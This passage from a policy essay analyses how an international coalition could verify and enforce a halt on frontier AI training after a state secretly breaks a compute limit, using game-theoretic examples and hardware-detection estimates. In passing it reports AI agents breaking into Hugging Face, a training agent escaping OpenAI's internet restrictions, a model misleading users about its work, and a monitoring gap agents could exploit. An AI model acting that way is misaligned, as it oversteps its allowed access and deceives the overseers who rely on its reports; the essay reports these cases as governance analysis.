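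In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgment is already dated: a year later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expected AI models to do most of its security work soon. A halt that still allowed existing models to be used for research would therefore leave a bigger gap now than it would have in 2025.

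### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses show how much can continue during a halt. In July 2026, hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks, but only on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Customers could also keep using existing models, as tbreak pointed out.

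The next pause was broader. In September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Tools are programs that let a model, for example, run code or browse the web, so this pause also restricted much of what the models could do for OpenAI's own researchers. It lasted 11 days. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said it resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

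OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In tests, the model had sometimes misled users about what it had done, and had carried on with tasks without checking with them. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the company hoped to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is the result of the first and broadest stage of training, before the developer adjusts the model's behaviour, so OpenAI kept a large part of the work that went into Astra.

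If a state made the same three announcements after a violation, journalists might report each one as a halt. Under the first, the state could keep training any model it didn't plan to release. Under the second, it could do very little with its best models while the pause lasted. Under the third, it could start building a successor the next day. North Korea and the United States disagreed in 2012 over whether a satellite launch counted as a missile test, and the meaning of "training" is at least as open to dispute.

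OpenAI itself decided what these pauses covered and when they ended. Gina Neff, a Cambridge academic quoted by tbreak, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company announced on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. A foreign government relying on public statements could have believed for those three weeks that training was still paused.

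### What inspectors could observe

Baker and colleagues divide checking into two tasks, much as nuclear inspectors do. AI inspectors must establish that declared computing is what the operator says it is, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. The paper describes six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip has run | Serious security problems, and older chips may need replacing |
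| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the total computing done | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in the official account | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
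| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and secret projects | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three technical methods are less developed than the others on the list. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect states could get around these methods until engineers have built and tested much better versions. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

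Measuring power use can help inspectors detect undeclared computing, but at a very large site even a small percentage error is enough to conceal a forbidden run. The operator declares each job, and inspectors rerun samples of the work on computers they trust to see whether the results match. They then use power meters to estimate how much computing the whole site has done, and check that the declared jobs account for all of it. If that estimate could be wrong by 5% at a site with 100,000 H100 chips, the operator could hide work equal to the output of 5,000 chips, which could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three days.

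Inspectors could also require slow cables between the chips. Chips exchange data much faster during training than when they are running a finished model, so the site could still serve customers but not train anything large. Scher and colleagues base this distinction on the methods of 2025, and reinforcement learning makes it less clear because much of the work is running the model on practice tasks. The draft would also ban research into training methods that work across many scattered sites, since these would weaken the restriction.

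Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 high-end chips from its size and power use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, so they would station inspectors on site or have the chips switched off until better technology is ready. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a capable state. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was published a year earlier.

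Records can be incomplete even when a company wants to monitor its own systems. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier that year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI had given the evaluators access, whereas inspectors in a state that had just broken an agreement would have to assume that somebody was tampering with the records.

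On this evidence, a halt on large new runs would be the easiest to verify because those runs need thousands of chips for months. Inspectors could also detect heavy research use if it occupied whole data centres. They would find modest retraining much harder to detect, and could easily miss a few copies of the model running on a few dozen chips. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use largely outside their scope, though they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even at that scale.

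### What time does to a halt

Rapid progress in AI affects a halt in two ways. It makes the frozen model less valuable, and it makes a secret successor cheaper.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold each year. They also cite a finding that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If both trends continued, after one year a rival's new model would be trained with 12 to 15 times as much effective computation as the frozen one. Companies replace their best models quickly for this reason. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI was still describing Astra as upcoming and planned to release the improved GPT-6.1 version that October.

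A frozen model therefore loses its lead quickly, but only if other developers keep training. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But under an agreement that stops everyone from training, a violator that is only told to stop keeps its advantage for as long as the agreement lasts. The other parties could let themselves train up to the violator's level under supervision. That would remove the advantage, but it would also let the violator set the new baseline and produce more of the models that the agreement was meant to prevent.

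Some of the model's abilities would lose value even if nobody else trained anything. For example, a model that is good at breaking into computers becomes less useful as people fix the flaws it exploits. During OpenAI's September pause, its agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. Other abilities would last much longer. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon could probably still do so five years later.

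The second effect makes a repeat of the forbidden run harder for inspectors to find. Suppose the original run used 10,000 H100 chips for about four months, or roughly 10²⁶ operations in total. If the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, repeating the run in the same time would take about 1,100 chips after two years and about 40 after five. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, the data centre would go from one that intelligence agencies can probably find to one that they would find only with great difficulty. More efficient chips would shrink the site further.

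The decline could also be faster or slower than that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven. But the trend comes from years of open research by thousands of people, and a ban on such research should slow it. This is why the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training. Even under a ban, the violator starts with an advantage because it knows how it trained the first model and can use any hidden copy to look for methods that need less computation.

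A limit that is adequate when the parties agree to a halt may be too loose a few years later. The draft lets the head of its technical body immediately tighten the limits on training and on unmonitored chips if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

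## Would a halt on the next training run be a more credible demand?

Suppose a state (the violator) secretly trains a model above an agreed limit, and the other parties (the coalition) find out after the run has ended. The coalition could demand that the violator delete the model, or it could accept that the model exists and threaten sanctions only if the violator starts another such run.

There is a good case for demanding only the halt. The coalition could watch for another large run, but it could never confirm that the violator had deleted every copy of the existing model, so it would not know when to lift sanctions tied to deletion. The violator would not have to destroy anything in public, and would give up only a model it doesn't have yet. In Schelling's terms, the demand moves from compellence towards deterrence, because the violator would make the next move.

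No government has tried this. The worked case below uses invented numbers, and its conclusions are inferences from the earlier models of the target and the coercer, not published findings.

### Would the coalition impose the sanctions?

Whether a halt would be a more credible demand depends on how the violator could retaliate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the AI chip supply chain depends on. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A violator that hosts one of these companies could withhold parts that the coalition's own data centres need. China hosts none of them, so cutting off its chip supply would hurt the coalition less, though China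 could retaliate with other exports.

In the earlier example, sanctions cost the coercer 20. Suppose the cost (*K*) is 50 when the violator has a strong place in the supply chain. The coalition still gains 5 in reputation (*R*) by carrying out its threat. Because it fears what the next model could do, it values a halt at 120 and a halt plus deletion at 150.

| | Halt only | Halt and deletion |
|---|---|---|
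| Value to the coalition (*V*) | 120 | 150 |
| Chance that sanctions succeed (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Return from enforcing (*sV* + *R*) | 65 | 20 |
| Cost of enforcing (*K*) | 50 | 50 |
| Worth enforcing? | Yes | No |

The smaller demand makes the threat more believable, but only when *K*, the cost of sanctions to the coalition, is between 20 and 65. Below 20 the coalition would enforce either demand, and above 65 it would enforce neither. As before, the advantage disappears if the larger demand is not much harder to get, which here means that the chance of obtaining deletion is above 30%.

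A violator with enough leverage may be able to wait for companies in the coalition to complain about missing parts, rather than persuade the coalition to drop its demand for deletion. If the coalition then reduces its demand, the violator may conclude that the coalition can't sustain sanctions, so the coalition would do well to keep the threatened penalty the same size.

The rules of an agreement could also hinder enforcement. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and needs consensus for new decisions, including ordering a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If either country violated the agreement, it could block the council's response. The draft lets a party act alone on credible evidence, first with measures such as trade restrictions and, as a last resort, with force. But the other power and any partners it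 could find would then have to bear the whole burden of enforcement.

### Would the violator comply?

This example uses the violator's values from the middle row of the earlier table. Its finished model is worth 30 to it (*S*), and the next one would be worth a further 40 (*G*). Sanctions would cost it 100 (*C*), and it believes there is a 70% chance that the coalition would impose them (*q*).

If it openly defied the halt, it would gain 40 and lose 70 on average, so it should comply. As in the earlier model, adding deletion would raise the loss from obeying to 70, or to 100 if it weighs losses double, so it would have no reason to agree.

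But the violator has already cheated once, so it might only pretend to delete the model, which would be easy. If the coalition had a 10% chance of finding a hidden copy, the violator would lose 7 on average by keeping one (0.1 × 0.7 × 100), far less than the 30 that the model is worth. The coalition might get a public promise of deletion more easily than the analysis of open refusal suggests, but the promise would be weak evidence that the violator had deleted the model.

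A secret training run is harder to hide. Let *d* be the chance that the coalition detects one. The violator keeps the halt only when

*dqC* > *G*.

With these numbers, 70*d* must exceed 40, so *d* must be above about 0.57. This is a demanding condition, because it already assumes that the violator takes the threat fairly seriously. If *q* were 0.5, *d* would have to exceed 0.8. If *q* were 0.4 or lower, even certain detection would not be enough. A violator that supplies the coalition with chips or memory has good reason to put *q* that low.

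The formula also assumes that the violator keeps the second model even if the coalition detects the run. If the coalition could stop the run as well as punish it, the violator would gain 40 only when it escaped detection, and the necessary *d* would fall to about 0.36. But stopping a run inside a major power's territory without its consent would take sabotage or an attack, which many coalition members would refuse to support.

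### How likely is detection?

At present, the coalition would have a good chance of finding a large site that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

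They draw partly on a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The authors warn that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. If a state deliberately hid a site, they cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

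So *d* is probably above 0.57 for an undisguised site with 10,000 chips and below it for a site with 1,000. A state planning its second violation would presumably try to hide it, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a sound basis for estimating *d* for a well-hidden site with 10,000 chips.

It would also need chips the coalition didn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that under its proposed US–Chinese agreement, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Even so, the missing 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips,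 enough for thirty sites of 10,000 each.

Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the same plan, say that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects that governments could see. This is less reassuring under a halt, because if everyone else has stopped training, even slow progress would extend the violator's lead.

The violator could also divide a run among many small sites. Baker and colleagues say undeclared training is getting harder to detect as this method becomes more successful. If training methods keep improving at their recent pace, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. The coalition could therefore start with a *d* well above 0.57 and lose that advantage within two years, even if the violator did nothing unusual to hide. A halt on large runs is still easier to verify than deletion, but it may soon become too hard to verify.

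### What if the model can help build its successor?

The halt loses much of its value if the violator can use the finished model to do the research for the next one, because chip inspectors would see no forbidden run. People disagree about how close AI is to doing this. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies claimed AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. They cited independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. They also described a possible feedback loop in which AI systems doing this research would produce far more capable AI within months or a few years. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, but that is a related skill, not the design of better models.

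Such help may not be decisive. The claims about code come from companies describing their own products, and code is only part of research. A person or model still has to choose which experiments to run, and the experiments need chips. A violator with only a few dozen hidden chips might think of many more training methods than it could test. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a sudden jump in capabilities would be surprising, given how steady progress has been, although a large breakthrough in methods could still catch a rival off guard.

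Suppose that in the worked case, the model's research could give the violator half of the 40 it wants from its next model without a forbidden run. The violator would then give up only 20 by keeping the halt, and a *d* of 0.29 would be enough to deter a secret run. But the halt would protect the coalition from only part of what it feared. If the halt's value to the coalition fell by half, from 120 to 60, the coalition would gain 35 and lose 50 by enforcing it. The threat would be worth carrying out only if sanctions had more than a 75% chance of success. So the violator would find the demand easier to accept, but would also have more reason to doubt that the coalition would enforce it.

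The research could also make a later run easier to hide. If it doubled the pace of improvement, the number of chips needed would fall from 10,000 to about 1,100 in one year instead of two.

If the halt ended, the violator could use all this research at once. Tom Davidson has made a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, and *Plan A* lists his objection under further work as a worry about "dry tinder". The plan would leave a lot of computing power idle or in other use, and governments could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the agreement broke down. North Korea's stored fuel rods posed the same problem in 2002.

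A halt therefore needs to restrict some research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways that states might check such restrictions, including several aimed at secret projects. It ranks them by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits, so the methods still need testing, and the list does not show that the coalition would catch a small team using a hidden model.

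### Responses before and after the model exists

Published proposals mostly focus on stopping a model before anyone finishes it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the duty to halt a forbidden training run applies only "if it is ongoing". For violations in general, the draft's article on disputes lets the council require more monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force. It does not mention deleting the model. Giving up hardware is still a rollback, and inspectors could check it much more easily than deletion.

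The draft would require even more of a violator that left the agreement, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It would remain subject to force if it went on to develop superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, says in its *Summary* (2026) that members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against states outside the agreement. A coalition that demanded only a halt would be asking for much less.

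*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a ban on developing, possessing or using AI systems above its highest limit. A state that finished such a model would therefore be in breach for as long as it kept a copy. The other parties could demand deletion under the treaty's existing rules, but if they settled for a halt on further training, they would be openly tolerating a continuing breach.

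In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward the best-known proposal for deterring AI projects without a treaty, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that could upset the balance of power, escalating from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. A state would have to expect rivals to disrupt its project before it was nearly complete. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

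MAIM is mainly a way to keep states from finishing dangerous AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a broader version in which threats of sabotage also keep states from using dangerous systems that already exist. If a state finishes a prohibited model anyway, a coalition could treat that model as the new baseline and apply the original version of MAIM to the next training run.

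Such a demand would not remove the difficulties that critics found in the original proposal. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can go back to the last saved version of a model and attacks would miss some of the chips. It also criticises Hendrycks's example of a red line, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, because by then a rival would have very little time to respond. A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, since each improvement in AI speeds up research a little more. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, likewise points to unclear red lines and to how little states can see of each other's projects.

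A limit on the size of a training run is a clearer line than "automated research", so the halt considered here avoids part of this criticism. The criticism still applies to automated research itself, because the violator already has a model and may be using it for that.

### Why would the violator obey a rule it has already broken?

The violator was already under a ban on large runs. If the coalition only repeats the ban, the violator has no obvious reason to take it more seriously the second time.

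If the violator broke the rule for a model worth 30, it presumably expected a penalty of less than 30, after allowing for the chance of escaping punishment. The next model is worth 40, so to stop it the coalition has to raise the expected penalty from below 30 to above 40. Letting the first breach go unpunished would move the violator's estimate of *q* in the wrong direction.

The coalition does have some ways to make a second ban more credible. The parties may never have agreed how to respond to the first violation, but they could now announce particular sanctions for another one and pass the necessary laws in advance. They would also know more about where the violator trained its model, who worked on it and how it hid the chips. They could use the first breach to insist on inspections. MIRI pointed out that MAIM has a circular problem, because states would need inspections to know when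 to threaten sabotage but would rely on that threat to get the inspections. A proven violation gives the coalition something it can punish without waiting for further evidence. That may be the strongest reason to think a repeated ban could work better than the original.

Late detection could undo this advantage. Suppose the coalition discovers the second model a month after the violator has finished it. The coalition would have the same reasons to accept this model as it had to accept the first, and it might again threaten sanctions only for the next run. A violator that expected this would not be deterred by the prospect of late detection. The threshold of 0.57 holds only if the coalition would impose the full sanctions for a finished second run, even though sanctions could no longer prevent it.

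An earlier trigger would help. MIRI recommends red lines that states can monitor well before anyone reaches dangerous AI, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. After a violation, the coalition could threaten sanctions if it found an undeclared cluster of chips or if the violator turned inspectors away, without having to prove that a run had started. These breaches would often come weeks or months before the end of a run. The violator would probably complain that it was being punished for paperwork violations, and some coalition members might agree.

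A halt on the next training run doesn't help if the main danger is the model that already exists. A model that could guide someone in making a biological weapon is no safer because its owner has promised not to train a better one. That is why Scher and colleagues want governments to halt training before anyone produces such a model. A halt is still worth having if the successor would be much more dangerous, but the coalition shouldn't describe it as a remedy for the violation.

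### What would other governments learn?

If the coalition demands only a halt, the violator keeps a model worth 30 and faces no penalty for training it. Any other state that could train a similar model would learn that a first violation goes unpunished. South Korean critics make much the same complaint about letting North Korea keep its weapons.

A would-be violator gains from a first breach unless the expected penalty is greater than 30. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that others will eventually discover its model, and a 70% chance that they will then punish it. The penalty would have to be larger than about 54, since 0.8 × 0.7 × 54 is just over 30. If it thought the chance of discovery was only 50%, the penalty would have to be about 86.

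Any other harm the violator suffers also counts towards this total. Foreign customers might stop buying its AI services, and other governments might insist on inspections that its military dislikes. It's also unfair to compare a halt with a deletion demand that works, because the demand might fail. If the coalition demanded deletion, met a refusal and did nothing, other governments would learn the same lesson about the first breach, and would also learn that the coalition doesn't carry out its threats. A halt is worse at deterring first violations only if the coalition could have obtained deletion or punished a refusal.

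### Adding to the halt

The coalition could combine a halt with other measures. The table compares four designs by how much harm the coalition would need to be able to inflict through sanctions. It assumes an 80% chance of detecting any breach and a 70% chance of punishing a detected one, so each unit of threatened harm counts as 0.56 units. It also assumes that the violator weighs losses and forgone gains equally.

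| Design | Sanctions needed | What it adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt alone | 71 | – | The violator keeps the whole first gain |
| Halt plus a fixed penalty for the first breach | 125 | Removes the profit from the first breach | The model is still in use |
| Halt plus limits that remove half the model's value | 98 | Restricts research and other large-scale use | Half the first gain, and small-scale use |
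| Halt plus a later cut in chips that costs the violator 20 | 107 | Makes a quick restart harder | The model, and full capacity until the cut |

A coalition that could inflict only 100 in sanctions, as in the worked case, could enforce the first and third designs but not the other two. If the violator weighed losses twice as heavily, the third design would require sanctions of 125 and the fourth 143, and the coalition could enforce only the halt by itself.

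The fixed penalty has to be something the coalition can impose by itself, such as a tariff or a two-year stop on chip deliveries. If the penalty required the violator's cooperation, for example in handing over chips, it would become part of what complying requires, and the violator might reject the halt because of it. The coalition should also announce when the penalty will end. Because the penalty applies whether or not the violator trains again, leaving it without an end date would look like proof that complying brings no relief.

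The coalition also has to bear the cost of penalizing the first breach even if the violator keeps the halt, whereas it has to impose the sanctions behind the halt only if the violator breaks it. If 100 in sanctions costs the coalition 50, a penalty of 54 costs it 27. If the violator supplies the coalition's memory chips, the coalition may decide that deterring other states is not worth that cost.

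Limits on use could reduce that cost. If inspectors in the violator's data centres kept the model from running there, and this removed half its value, the violator would have only 15 left to gain from the first breach. A penalty of 27 would then be enough and would cost the coalition about 13. The halt, the limits and the smaller penalty would need a total of 125 in sanctions, the same as the halt with the full penalty, and would also restrict research on a successor. The combination therefore looks better than any single addition, provided that the coalition can muster that much pressure. It relies heavily on the assumption of 80% detection, which the coalition might achieve for a model that fills whole data centres, but hardly for one running on a few dozen chips.

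A later reduction would follow the example of Iran, where the 2013 freeze led to the 2015 rollback. The coalition would do better to aim the reduction at chips than at the model, because inspectors can count chips and the violator would need them to resume large-scale training. The coalition could lift most of its sanctions when the violator accepted monitoring of the halt, and the rest when the violator had given up the agreed number of chips.

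The coercer could also wait for the model to lose value and then ask for deletion. If the model were worth 5 to the violator instead of 30, the violator might delete it to end the remaining sanctions. But if the halt covered everyone, the model could keep much of its value for years.
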